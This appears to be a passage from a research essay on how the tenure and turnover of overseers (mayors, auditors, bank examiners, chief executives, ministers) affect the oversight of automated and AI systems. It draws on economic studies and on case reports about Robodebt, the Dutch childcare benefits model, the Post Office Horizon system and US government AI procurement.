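Projects took longer under mayors with longer tenures, and those mayors also paid more for standard goods and services, whose quality varies less. Both findings count against the idea that experienced mayors pay more because they know which firms do better work. Collusion is a plausible explanation, although the study has no direct evidence of wrongdoing. It did find that new mayors were more likely to replace the official who runs the auctions. Replacing staff seems to have disrupted the schools in Brazil, but in Italy it may have broken up collusion between the town hall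 and local builders.

These results do not contradict those of the Argentine lottery, because the Italian study measures time already served, while the lottery changed the time remaining. The 1993 reform helped separate the two, since some second-term mayors could run again and others could not. Mayors who could not run again attracted about 10% more bidders and gave fewer contracts to local firms, so a short horizon did not make procurement worse on average. One reason may be that they still had a reputation to protect, much like Holmstrom's managers. Of these mayors, 46% later won another post in the same administration, usually a less senior one such as councillor.

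The best tenure for a mayor may be neither very short nor very long, since a new mayor can be about to leave and an entrenched one can be sure of staying. Coviello and Gagliarducci cite Mexican data on unofficial payments by firms, in which corruption was worst when officials had little time or a long time left in office.

### Rotating inspectors and auditors

Inspectors need to know an organisation well enough to find its problems and remain independent enough to report them. The table gives an invented example in which knowledge grows quickly at first and independence declines later.

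| Year in post | Faults the inspector finds | Found faults the inspector reports | Faults found and reported | Average per year so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 75% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 80% | 97% | 78% | 71% |
| 4 | 83% | 93% | 77% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 85% | 88% | 75% | 72.9% |
| 6 | 85% | 82% | 70% | 72.4% |

The inspector performs best in year three, but the agency should keep them until the end of year five. A replacement would start again at 60%, so rotating is worthwhile only when the next year's result would fall below the average so far. If the successor could first work alongside the old inspector and start at 70%, rotating every four years would do as well as every five. A good handover therefore lets the agency protect independence with less loss of performance.

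*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz) found that audit firms use "shadowing" to prepare for a new lead partner. After a scheduled change, audits took more hours and brought in lower fees, which is consistent with the new partner having to learn the client's business. The study found no decline in audit quality as partners neared the end of their term, and little evidence that a new partner's fresh perspective improved it. The sample was large, with 2,385 mandatory changes according to CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication. But because partners may not stay beyond five years, the data cannot show what would happen to quality after ten.

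Bank supervision gives stronger reasons to worry about independence. State and federal agencies take turns supervising many American banks on a fixed schedule, so a bank cannot choose the more lenient agency when it gets into trouble. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors. Banks also reported more bad loans under federal supervision. Agarwal and colleagues attribute part of the difference to industry capture and part to differences in staff.

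In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found that stricter supervision during the global financial crisis made banks recognise more of their losses. They too relied on the rotation schedule, according to their 2026 slides of the same title. Both studies concern agencies taking turns, not individuals changing jobs. They show that a second agency with different habits can uncover problems that the first tolerated, but a new examiner from the same lenient agency might tolerate them as well.

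Evidence on individual bank examiners comes mostly from their own accounts. GAO found in 2024 that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, did not require certain case managers to rotate. According to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture': GAO*, several examiners described managers who overrode their assessments of a bank without consulting the examination team or giving adequate support. Starling Insights' *US GAO Urges FDIC to Rotate Case Manager Examiners* (2026) reports that GAO was still urging the FDIC to introduce rotation that year. These accounts show that the danger is real, but they don't show how often rotation would prevent it.

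### Short terms, sudden exits and simultaneous replacement

The lotteries show that short terms alone can reduce effort, even when everyone knows the end date and nobody has left yet. The evidence that sudden exits do harm is weaker. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, found early changes of partner more disruptive than scheduled ones, but early changes often follow problems with the audit, so the lack of warning may not cause the disruption.

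Replacing many people at once is probably worse than replacing one. The 2017 paper found that switching to another audit firm, which usually replaces the whole team, was more disruptive than a scheduled change of partner, but a new firm also has different methods. In Brazil, heads and teachers changed schools in the same year, but these changes also followed an uncertain election and brought in less experienced heads. No study here isolates the effect of replacing many people at once.

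None of these studies covers AI oversight, and the closest comparison depends on the post.

| AI oversight post | Closest comparison | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Minister responsible for an AI system | Argentine and American legislators | A minister can lose the post on any day, and usually has more power over spending |
| Official who owns a contract with an AI vendor | Italian mayors | The official is appointed, and changing vendor may be harder than choosing another builder |
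| Engineers who monitor a deployed system | Brazilian school staff | A new minister may have no power to replace them |
| Examiners at a government AI testing centre | Bank examiners and audit partners | AI developers may be free to refuse access, and the models change faster than a bank's loans |
| Head of safety at an AI company | Audit partners | The company being overseen employs the overseer and can dismiss them |

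For a minister, the main risk is neglect of work whose benefits come late. A contract owner who stays for ten years may know the system better than anyone but also be the least willing to tell the vendor that it has failed. Moving that official to another contract would lose some expertise, but much less if the engineers stayed. If the engineers moved at the same time, only the vendor would know how the system works.

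These natural experiments apply least well to the head of safety. An audit partner works for a separate firm with other clients and can lose one client without losing their job. A head of safety who objects to a product has no such protection and may leave because of the objection. A short tenure could then mean that the overseer was conscientious and the company did not listen, so we can learn little from the number of departures unless we know the reasons.

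## Company data on chief executives near the end of their tenure

A chief executive is also an overseer, because they set the budgets and deadlines that a company's head of safety works within. Listed companies publish their spending and much of their chief executives' pay, so researchers can check whether chief executives who are about to leave spend differently.

In companies, the horizon problem comes partly from accounting. Companies usually charge research against profit in the year they pay for it, but spread the cost of a factory over many years. Suppose a research project costs $10 million now and brings in $5 million a year from the third year to the seventh. A chief executive who receives 1% of profit as a bonus and stays all seven years gains $150,000 by approving it, ignoring discounting. One who leaves after two years loses $100,000, and their successor collects the bonuses on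 the $25 million.

### Research budgets in the final years

Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, found that chief executives in research-intensive industries spent less on research and development in their final years in office. The cuts were smaller where the chief executive owned more of the company's shares. This fits the theory, because a share price can reflect profits that will arrive after the chief executive retires.

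A company in trouble might both cut research and replace its chief executive, which would produce the same pattern without any horizon problem. *Executive Compensation and Horizon Incentives* (2012), a later presentation of the study, reports two checks on this explanation. The research cuts were not associated with poor company performance, or with cuts to investments whose costs are spread over several years in the accounts. A company short of money would probably have cut those investments as well as research. The checks are indirect, though, because executives were not randomly assigned to be in their final year.

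Other researchers disagree. Cziraki and Xu (2014), in *CEO Job Security and Risk-Taking*, cite Murphy and Zimmerman's argument that changes in performance before a departure more often cause the departure risk than result from it. Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, found that spending on research and advertising tended to be largest in executives' final years. They had expected cuts in those years, because executives receive bonuses based on profit and tend to leave before long investments pay off.

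The two results may be less contradictory than they look. If a research budget of 100 was due to grow by 5% a year, it would reach about 122 in the fifth year. A departing chief executive could spend 118 instead, and that would still be the largest budget of the five years. Whether this counts as a cut depends on what a chief executive who was staying would have spent, which nobody observes.

Comparisons between companies can also mislead, because older companies in slow-moving industries may have older chief executives and also need less research. Short horizons would then go with low research spending even if no chief executive ever cut it. *The CEO career horizon problem*, a master's thesis by Lammertink (2022), reports that Cazier (2011) attributed earlier findings to this kind of bias.

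Boards may also prevent the cuts. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* cites evidence from Cheng (2004) that as a chief executive nears retirement, pay committees adjust the executive's contract to deter opportunistic cuts in research. If so, a study may find no final-year cut because the board prevented it, and executives could still be tempted to cut spending that the board can't see.

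### Profit targets and share sales

A chief executive can have a short horizon even when they aren't about to leave. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked finance executives at 401 companies what they would do if profit looked likely to fall just short of a target. The table shows the percentage who agreed that their company might take each step.

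| Possible response | All | Younger chief executive | Older chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut spending on research, advertising, maintenance and similar items | 79.9% | 81.8% | 74.3% |
| Delay a new project, at a small loss of value | 55.3% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Change accounting assumptions | 7.9% | 7.4% | 10.0% |

Maintenance is the item closest to AI monitoring, but the question grouped it with research and advertising, so the answers don't show how many companies would cut maintenance alone.

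The survey is often cited for its finding that 78% of executives would sacrifice long-term value for smoother profits. That total includes 52% who would make a small sacrifice, 24% a moderate one and 2% a large one. Only about a tenth of the people approached responded, and they described hypothetical choices. Executives may also have been reluctant to admit to harmful decisions, so the true figures could be higher.

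None of these questions were about executives' final years in the job. Companies with older chief executives were less willing to delay a project, which is the opposite of what we would expect if nearing retirement simply made executives favor short-term results, although the difference is significant only at the 10% level. Over three-quarters of respondents said that concern for a manager's outside reputation helped explain the wish to hit targets. Managers with the longest careers ahead may feel this pressure most, as in Holmstrom's model.

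Share sales offer a better test of cause and effect. Chief executives receive shares and options that they can sell or exercise only after a set period, when the awards *vest*. One who plans to sell this quarter has a reason to care about this quarter's share price, even with ten years left in the job. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, used this to estimate, in simplified form,

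change in investment = β · value vesting this quarter + controls + company, year and quarter effects + error

The data cover 26,724 quarterly observations of chief executives and their companies, with pay data from 2006 to 2010. When the value of a chief executive's vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, growth in research and capital spending was lower by about 0.2% of total assets a year, or about $1.8 million for a company with the median assets of $856 million. Chief executives also sold $140,000 more in shares in the same quarter, and their companies were more likely to issue optimistic profit guidance, often just before the sales.

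Boards mostly set vesting dates several years ahead, so the investment prospects in a given quarter are unlikely to have determined which awards vested then. A board could still have timed awards to vest when it expected good projects to run out. Edmans and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only awards granted at least two years earlier, reasoning that few boards can forecast a particular quarter that far ahead. The result held. Some awards vest when the company reaches a profit target, and cutting investment could help it reach one. Excluding those awards also made little difference.

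It is harder to show that the cuts did damage. If chief executives usually invest too much, pressure from the share price might stop wasteful projects. Edmans and colleagues found no accompanying improvement in operating costs or sales growth, which suggests that the cuts were not part of a general drive for efficiency. But they could see only how much a company invested, not whether the abandoned projects were worthwhile. In *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, Edmans (2019) describes this as a difficulty for the whole field.

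The chief executive's age and tenure had no detectable direct effect on investment growth in this study. The evidence that short-term incentives in general affect investment is therefore stronger than the evidence that approaching departure does. The effect of vesting may be modest because chief executives still had a lot to lose. On average, $785,000 vested in a quarter, while $5.7 million remained unvested. Deferred pay is meant to give executives this kind of stake in later results, which a minister or agency head usually lacks.

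### Time left on a contract

Many American chief executives have fixed-term contracts, and dismissing them costs a company less as the end date approaches. John Mack signed a five-year contract with Morgan Stanley in 2005. Cziraki and Xu calculate that dismissing him would have cost the bank more than $182 million in 2006 and, at the same rate of pay, $45 million in 2009.

Cziraki and Xu collected 3,954 fixed-term chief executive contracts that began between 1992 and 2008. Among chief executives with the same tenure, being a year closer to the contract's expiry raised the chance of departure by 21%. When the chance of departure rose by one standard deviation, the volatility of the company's shares fell by 0.17 percentage points, about 6% of its average. Cziraki and Xu attribute this largely to lower investment. They found no sign that chief executives at risk of departure took on risky projects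 to save their jobs.

The study compares each chief executive over time at the same company, so lasting differences between cautious and adventurous executives don't affect the results. Contract renewals reset the time remaining but not the time served, which helps separate the effects of the two. A board might still choose a contract length to fit an investment plan, so Cziraki and Xu also predicted each contract's length from earlier contracts and got similar results.

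This method works less well near the end of a contract, the period of most interest. In the published version of *CEO Turnover and Volatility under Long-Term Employment Contracts*, Cziraki and Groen-Xu (2019) found that turnover becomes more sensitive to performance in that period. A chief executive who invests less in the last year may be trying to win a renewal, much like Rogoff's incumbents, rather than ignoring what happens afterwards.

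A chief executive's contract length also seems to affect what kind of research a company does. *CEO Contract Horizon and Innovation* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Groen-Xu, 2015) estimates that an extra year on the contract leads to higher-quality innovation. The estimate relies partly on regulation that limits contract length, which can shorten a contract for reasons unrelated to the company's research plans. Such limits affect only companies that would otherwise have chosen longer contracts, so the result may not hold for other companies. Chief executives with longer horizons also put more money into exploratory research and gave their heads of research longer-term incentives. If this pattern extends to AI, a chief executive with a short horizon could give the people who run the monitoring shorter-term incentives, even if those people expect to stay for years.

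Long projects can also lengthen tenures. *Investing in Innovation and CEO Termination* examined companies affected by new tax credits for research. These companies innovated more and became less likely to dismiss their chief executives, especially when their projects took a long time. In *Horizon problem and firm innovation*, Cho and Kim (2017) used ten years of data on 681 American companies and found fewer breakthrough innovations at those whose chief executives had short career horizons. Because innovation can affect tenure, this association could run in either direction.

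Longer contracts have costs too. *The costs and benefits of long-term CEO contracts* covers 3,717 contracts and uses differences between state courts to separate the effect of contract length from other causes. Longer horizons were associated with more investment, but chief executives on short contracts made fewer acquisitions and did better with those they made. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue instead that a shorter first contract leads to more acquisitions, because it creates time pressure and buying another company is a quick way to respond. Their focus on initial contracts could explain part of the disagreement, since a new chief executive may feel the most pressure to make a mark.

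### Younger deputies and new chief executives

In the model by Acharya and colleagues, a deputy who expects to take over the company makes a selfish chief executive look further ahead. This is consistent with a study of large and medium-sized American companies from 1992 to 2016, described in George Mason University's *Age gap C suite makes companies more innovative* (2023). Companies with a larger age gap between the chief executive and the other senior executives obtained more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. Gao, one of the researchers, attributes this to the deputies' longer-term outlook. But the pattern could also arise because boards that want innovation hire younger deputies, and the age gap does not show whether any of the deputies expected promotion.

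Keeping a chief executive longer delays the problems of a short remaining tenure, but it may also hold back innovation. In *New Dogs New Tricks*, Bereskin and Hsu (2011) found that companies produced more patents, and that those patents were cited more often, in the three to five years after a change of chief executive. The increase was larger under internal successors. These findings are consistent with long-serving chief executives becoming attached to old methods, and the advantage of insiders suggests that a company can gain a fresh view without losing all its experience.

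The explanation is uncertain because boards often change the chief executive when they already want a new direction, and patents granted soon after a handover may come from research that the predecessor funded. Bereskin and Hsu measured what happened after a chief executive left, not how adaptability changes with each year in post. Pan, Wang and Weisbach, whom Edmans and colleagues cite, found that investment increases with tenure, so a chief executive who has become less adaptive may not spend less, but may put the money into familiar projects.

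### How often chief executives leave

Cziraki and Xu cite figures from Kaplan and Minton showing that annual turnover of chief executives rose from 13% in 1992–1997 to 17% in 1998–2005. If constant, these rates correspond to average tenures of about 7.7 and 5.9 years. The average length of fixed-term contracts also fell, from 3.8 years for those starting in 1995 to 2.8 years for those starting in 2008.

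According to exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*, forced CEO exits reached a record 134 in 2024 and stayed near that level in 2025. Companies rarely admit to forcing out a chief executive, so exechange scores each departure on signs such as short notice, a falling share price and a short tenure. Laxman Narasimhan, who left Starbucks in August 2024 after seventeen months, met nine of its criteria. The count can rise simply because exechange follows more companies, so it doesn't measure the turnover rate.

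In *AI can't remember what your company learned the hard way*, Dressel (2026) writes that boards are replacing chief executives at the fastest pace in more than a decade. He gives no figures, and his firm sells archive services to companies worried about losing their history.

Even at 17% a year, chief executives leave less often than many of the public officials discussed earlier. The audit in the earlier example would be worth about 17 to a chief executive facing that rate, well above its cost of 10. The incentive to order it could be much weaker in the final year of a contract, or once the board has begun looking for a successor. A wave of dismissals at other companies might also make chief executives who keep their jobs expect shorter tenures.

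### From research budgets to AI monitoring

*Horizon to Sustainability*, the closest of these studies to safety spending, found that companies performed better on corporate social responsibility when their chief executives' pay vested over a longer period. Social responsibility resembles AI safety in that many of the benefits go to people outside the company. The result is only an association, and a board that cares about those people may both choose longer vesting periods and push for social responsibility.

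Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, applies the idea of corporate short-termism to AI. He argues that managers see plausible AI output, conclude that it has replaced human skill, and hire fewer people. The company saves money at once, but years later it may lack employees who understand its systems well enough to check or repair them. If so, a chief executive could raise this year's profit by hiring fewer of the people a successor will need to monitor AI.

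Rohde presents this as a conceptual synthesis, and he does not measure executive horizons or their effects. Part of his evidence is a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, in which experienced software developers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools. Those tools are too old for the trial to show how much checking AI-written code needs in late 2026. The argument about lost expertise could still hold with better tools, since a company may need its experts most when a reliable system fails in an unfamiliar way.

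Applying the company studies to AI monitoring is therefore an inference. Research spending usually has its own line in a company's accounts, so shareholders and pay committees can notice a cut. But monitoring costs are usually scattered among salaries, computing bills and outside contracts. If a company with a research budget of $500 million cut AI monitoring from $5 million to $3 million, the saving would equal 0.4% of the research budget, and few people outside the team would know. Without the restraint Cheng found on research cuts, the incentive to neglect monitoring may be stronger, and an economist working from published accounts would have more trouble detecting the neglect.

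On the other hand, saving $2 million would do little for a large company's profit, so a chief executive trying to hit a target would probably try other measures first. Avoiding a delay may be more tempting, because postponing a major launch for further testing can cost far more than the tests. Some AI failures also appear within weeks, while the person who approved the launch is still in charge.

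Companies could make this testable by reporting each quarter what they spend on monitoring their major deployments. Researchers could then compare that spending between quarters when many of a chief executive's shares vest and quarters when few do, as Edmans and colleagues did for investment.

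## Case reports: public systems that outlasted the people responsible

The statistical studies compare many officials. Inquiries into failed public systems follow one automated system from overseer to overseer, which none of those studies does, and often have access to internal emails and sworn testimony. They can establish who knew about a problem, when they knew and what they told their successors, but not how often a change of overseer does harm, because governments rarely hold an inquiry into a system that works.

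This selection can also make turnover look more harmful than it is. A system that runs for ten years under overseers who each stay two years will go through four handovers whether or not it fails, so four handovers in a failed system's history are not evidence that they caused the failure. A case is more informative when the records show that a particular handover lost or blocked something.

### Robodebt: a legal doubt older than the scheme

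Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 under a series of official names, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. It was automated, but it used simple arithmetic instead of a model that learns from data.

The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the department asked for evidence that the report was correct. It demanded repayment from people who couldn't provide any.

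Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over the whole year, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights they were on benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in July 2023 that the method, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. InQueensland's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023) reports that more than A$750 million was wrongly recovered from 381,000 people.

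Officials recorded the legal problem before the scheme began. Human Services proposed averaging in June 2014. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, asked its own lawyers, who advised in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) reports that when Human Services tested the method in 2014, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand.

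When Social Services objected again in January 2015, Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from its draft brief. On 20 February, Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed a version that still said the proposal needed new legislation. On 25 March, a Cabinet committee approved a version that did not mention averaging and included an assurance that the way the department assessed income would not change.

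Four people served as the minister in charge of Human Services while the scheme was in operation, one of them twice.

| Minister | Head of Human Services | What happened to the legal doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Marise Payne, to September 2015 | Kathryn Campbell | Cabinet committee approved a proposal that left out averaging |
| Stuart Robert, to February 2016 | Campbell | A compliance officer began raising concerns internally in early 2016 |
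| Alan Tudge, to December 2017 | Campbell, then Renée Leon from September 2017 | Public criticism, an Ombudsman's investigation and a tribunal decision against averaging |
| Michael Keenan, to May 2019 | Leon | An outside law firm and the government's own solicitors gave draft advice |
| Stuart Robert, from May 2019 | Leon | The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaging was unlawful, and it stopped in November |

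### What the Robodebt handovers changed

Leon's arrival as department head was the first of three handovers that helped keep the scheme going. She later testified that Campbell had advised her to look for more savings in compliance work, because "that's where there was money to be found" (InDaily, *Bureaucrat who ‘took credit’ for robodebt to front inquiry again*, 2023). In March 2018, Leon read about a tribunal decision that criticised the scheme and asked her chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, "Did we make an error?" Musolino replied that the department had not.

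The Royal Commission considered it reasonable for a new department head to rely on that answer. It also identified a reason Musolino might not have been candid. She had not warned the department's leaders in 2017 that their legal position was weak, and a warning in 2018 would have led Leon to ask why. On this account, someone who knew about the problem was still in the department but had an interest in keeping it from the newcomer. Her incentive was similar to that of the vendor in the earlier models, which could gain by hiding part of its record from the next overseer.

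Keenan's briefing as incoming minister had much the same effect. Officials told him that the scheme's legal basis was sound and that the Ombudsman had endorsed its ability to calculate debts accurately. The Ombudsman's report did not support that description. Keenan testified that he would have read the report, so he could have noticed the discrepancy, but his briefing gave him little reason to look for one.

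The third handover took place inside Social Services. Allyson Essex, a manager there, had asked for outside legal advice on averaging, and the law firm Clayton Utz sent a draft in August 2018. Essex said she told her successor, Brenton Philp, about the draft when he took over. Philp denied this, and the Royal Commission believed him. The department paid the firm's invoice but never had the advice finalised, and it went on raising unlawful debts for more than a year.

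By then, Campbell had moved from Human Services to become head of Social Services. Anyone who took the Clayton Utz advice to the department's head would have been giving it to the person who had run Human Services when it created the scheme. The Royal Commission suggested that this may have been why Essex delayed until she left. A count of turnover would show a new department head in September 2017, but Campbell had already overseen this system from her previous post.

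### Why turnover explains only part of Robodebt

Campbell had led Human Services since March 2011. She was in charge while the scheme was designed and for about 26 of the 52 months it operated, including the first half of 2017, when public criticism was strongest. Her tenure of six and a half years was long compared with those of the officials discussed earlier, so a short tenure can't explain what happened in those months.

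Concealment explains more of it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the 2015 proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. In January 2015 Wilson had received clear advice against averaging, so the Ombudsman's investigation failed partly because of someone who had stayed and knew the history.

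The same investigation cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including Campbell, Musolino and Morrison. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell knew the 2015 proposal would mislead Cabinet. The Australian Public Service Commission, which examined the evidence afresh, did not find that she had misled Cabinet, but found that she had failed to make sure the department sought legal advice in 2017. The two accounts differ on what she intended, but in both, the department's leadership failed to deal with a known doubt.

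Budget targets made the scheme expensive to stop. The government expected it to save A$4.7 billion. According to InQueensland, it delivered A$406 million and cost A$971 million. The Royal Commission found that the focus on promised savings meant it was "never an option to stop", and any minister who tried would have had to find the missing billions elsewhere. A minister with ten years in the post would have faced the same pressure as one with five months.

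Legal review was weak throughout. By January 2017, eighteen months after the launch, Human Services had not obtained advice on whether its use of averaging was lawful. The two departments also failed to share the advice they did obtain. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* counts this among their most significant failings. The most important document was at Social Services, so better records at Human Services would not have helped much.

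New overseers sometimes asked better questions than established ones. Barry Jackson, an acting head of Human Services, requested legal advice on averaging on 6 January 2017. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had the work stopped, although the Australian Public Service Commission later found that allegation unsubstantiated. Early in her tenure, Leon also asked whether the scheme was lawful. But by March 2019 she was assuring the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain", and she did not correct this when government solicitors gave her contrary advice later that month.

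Two welfare recipients forced the government to address the issue by suing it in February and June 2019. The Solicitor-General's advice arrived on 24 September, but Robert did not learn of it until 29 October. He had first held the post for five months four years earlier, too briefly to have learned much about a scheme that was just starting.

The Australian Public Service Commission did not publish its findings until September 2024, seven years after Campbell left Human Services. It found 12 breaches of the public service code by Campbell and 13 by Leon, but it could not punish either because both had left the public service. For five years, they must disclose the findings if asked when they seek government work. In the earlier example, an official had to expect at least 17% of the usual blame for the audit to be worthwhile. Judging by Robodebt, an official could reasonably have expected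 less, at least in formal penalties, though both former department heads suffered very public damage to their reputations.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

From 2013 to 2020, the Dutch tax administration used a model to decide which applications for childcare benefit its staff should check by hand. The model learned from past cases, which makes it closer to modern AI than Robodebt was. It gave each application a risk score based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and an official who received a high-risk file could not see why the model had selected it. The Dutch data protection authority later found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

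Four junior finance ministers oversaw the benefits office in those years. Frans Weekers left in January 2014, Eric Wiebes served until October 2017 and Menno Snel until December 2019, and Alexandra van Huffelen took over in January 2020. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, gave the clearest written warning in a March 2017 memo. She advised that the administration had wronged a group of parents in a fraud investigation and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. Snel took office seven months later, and Parliament did not learn of the memo until 2020.

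Palmen's memo covered the treatment of those parents, not the risk model, so a minister who read it would still not have known how the model chose people. Other causes did more harm than the handovers. After a widely reported fraud in 2013, politicians demanded tougher enforcement. Officials often made parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small error or a missing payment, and the highest administrative court upheld this practice until October 2019. The model affected whom officials investigated, but the repayment rules turned a mistake into a debt of tens of thousands of euros.

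A parliamentary inquiry criticised ministers, officials, Parliament and the courts in December 2020, and the whole government resigned the following month. Wiebes, by then minister of economic affairs, left politics because of his time in a post he had given up more than three years earlier. The Dutch case is an exception to the pattern in Robodebt because at least one former overseer lost a job over an earlier one, though only after a national scandal.

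### Horizon: two decades of changing managers

Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, is a useful comparison even though it did not use AI. People in authority trusted its output over the word of the accused subpostmasters, who run local branches, for much longer than either welfare system lasted. Its errors created apparent shortfalls in the subpostmasters' accounts, and the Post Office treated the shortfalls as theft. Around 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

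While Horizon was in use, the Post Office separated from Royal Mail in 2012, and its chief executives and the ministers responsible for it changed. Its chair, Nigel Railton, said in a statement by the Post Office (2025) that "lots of people made choices over two decades" which caused serious harm. With so many people involved, each could assume that predecessors had already settled whether Horizon was reliable.

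But the public inquiry found that senior and less senior employees knew, or at least should have known, that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. In July 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that an expert witness from Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office did not give that advice to convicted subpostmasters until 2020. Paula Vennells was chief executive from 2012 to 2019, so for most of that time turnover at the top can't explain why the Post Office didn't disclose the advice.

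It is still unclear how much knowledge was lost in handovers and how much people withheld. The inquiry has divided its history of Horizon into five volumes, and its chair reported in July 2026 that he was still months from finishing them (Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). He intends to publish them together because the events are closely connected. Until then, Horizon is stronger evidence that an error can persist through many changes of management than that those changes caused it to persist.

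### What AI buyers leave for the next official

The three scandals involved systems that failed badly enough to attract a public inquiry, but ordinary procurement can create smaller versions of the same problem. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI acquisitions, covering 44 contracts and agreements, at the US Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the whole government. None of the four agencies had a policy requiring officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically. Officials at all four said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

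Two of the acquisitions were at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). One was for AI that assessed building damage from aerial images after disasters. FEMA had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract, so it couldn't share the results with other federal agencies and the states, which also needed them for disaster recovery. Staff had also noticed that the model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record, and FEMA then continued with the vendor for another 12 months.

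The other FEMA system used generative AI to help communities draft plans to reduce damage from natural disasters. A new contract would have taken too long to meet key deadlines, so officials used an existing one, which limited the AI terms they could add. They could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. By February 2026, FEMA had retired both systems.

The contracts had these gaps from the first day, so turnover did not cause them, but it would affect how hard they are to deal with. A new official who reads a contract can see that it gives no right to demand tests, though fixing this may require another negotiation. Reading it won't tell the official that the model confuses one kind of house with another, because FEMA staff and the vendor discussed this only in conversation.

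Veterans Affairs lost knowledge in a similar way when it dropped SoKat, a system meant to find signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. Officials decided in January 2023 that the improvement it offered was too small to justify the extra cost. Stopping a weak project before it entered routine use may well have been good oversight. But they wrote down no lessons, although the department had several other AI projects for suicide prevention, so the next team could have spent money learning the same thing.

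Agencies sometimes acquire AI without asking for it. GSA, for example, bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor offered a chatbot as an extra. In such cases, a later overseer who looks for the original reasons for using AI may find that nobody had to give any.

GAO chose the 13 acquisitions for variety, so they don't show how common these problems are across the government. It also didn't count how many of the officials involved had left. Its findings show how little a successor would inherit, but not how often this caused problems.

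### When project owners keep changing

In the British evidence on project owners, by contrast, turnover is well documented but its effect is hard to isolate. In 2013 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, examined the early years of Universal Credit. This programme combined six welfare benefits into one and needed a large new computer system. The people running it changed repeatedly in 2012 and 2013. David Pitchford took charge in February 2013, and Howard Shiplee replaced him in May. The auditors found weak management and poor governance, and the department responsible wrote off tens of millions of pounds of software.

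Changes of leadership probably made it harder to follow a consistent plan. The auditors also criticised an over-ambitious timetable, poor control of suppliers and a culture of reporting good news. These would have given the department reasons to replace its managers, so the problems probably caused some of the turnover, as with the early changes of audit partner discussed above.

Neil Couling became Universal Credit's senior responsible owner in 2014 and stayed for about a decade. The programme became much more stable, and it coped with a surge in claims at the start of the pandemic in 2020. His long tenure plausibly helped, because he had to live with the results of his own decisions. But he took over after the programme had been reset, with a slower timetable and a new approach to building the software. We can't tell from one programme how much of the improvement came from keeping the same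 owner. The Ajax armoured vehicle programme remained in trouble even though each of its former owners stayed for more than two years.

### Introductory prices and the official who renews

In August 2025, GSA announced agreements that made AI services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google available across the US government. OpenAI and Anthropic charged each agency $1 for a year, and Google charged 47 cents. Officials could announce access to leading models at almost no cost, and agency heads could offer a chatbot to all their staff without finding money for it. Whoever held those posts a year later would have to decide whether the service was worth a normal price.

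A low first price can lock an official's successor into a supplier even if the contract has no exit charge. Suppose an agency pays $1 for the first year, and its staff build their procedures around the service. In the second year, a competing service would cost $2 million, plus $1 million for retraining and testing. The first supplier can then charge almost $3 million and still be the less expensive option that year. The successor has to justify that price after the official who signed the first contract has taken credit for the saving.

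This needn't happen. A one-year agreement commits an agency to much less than a five-year contract, and the agency can use a cheap trial to learn what it needs before spending heavily. With three suppliers available, it can also keep switching costs low by using more than one. The risk depends on whether someone uses the cheap year to measure what the service is worth and what leaving would cost.

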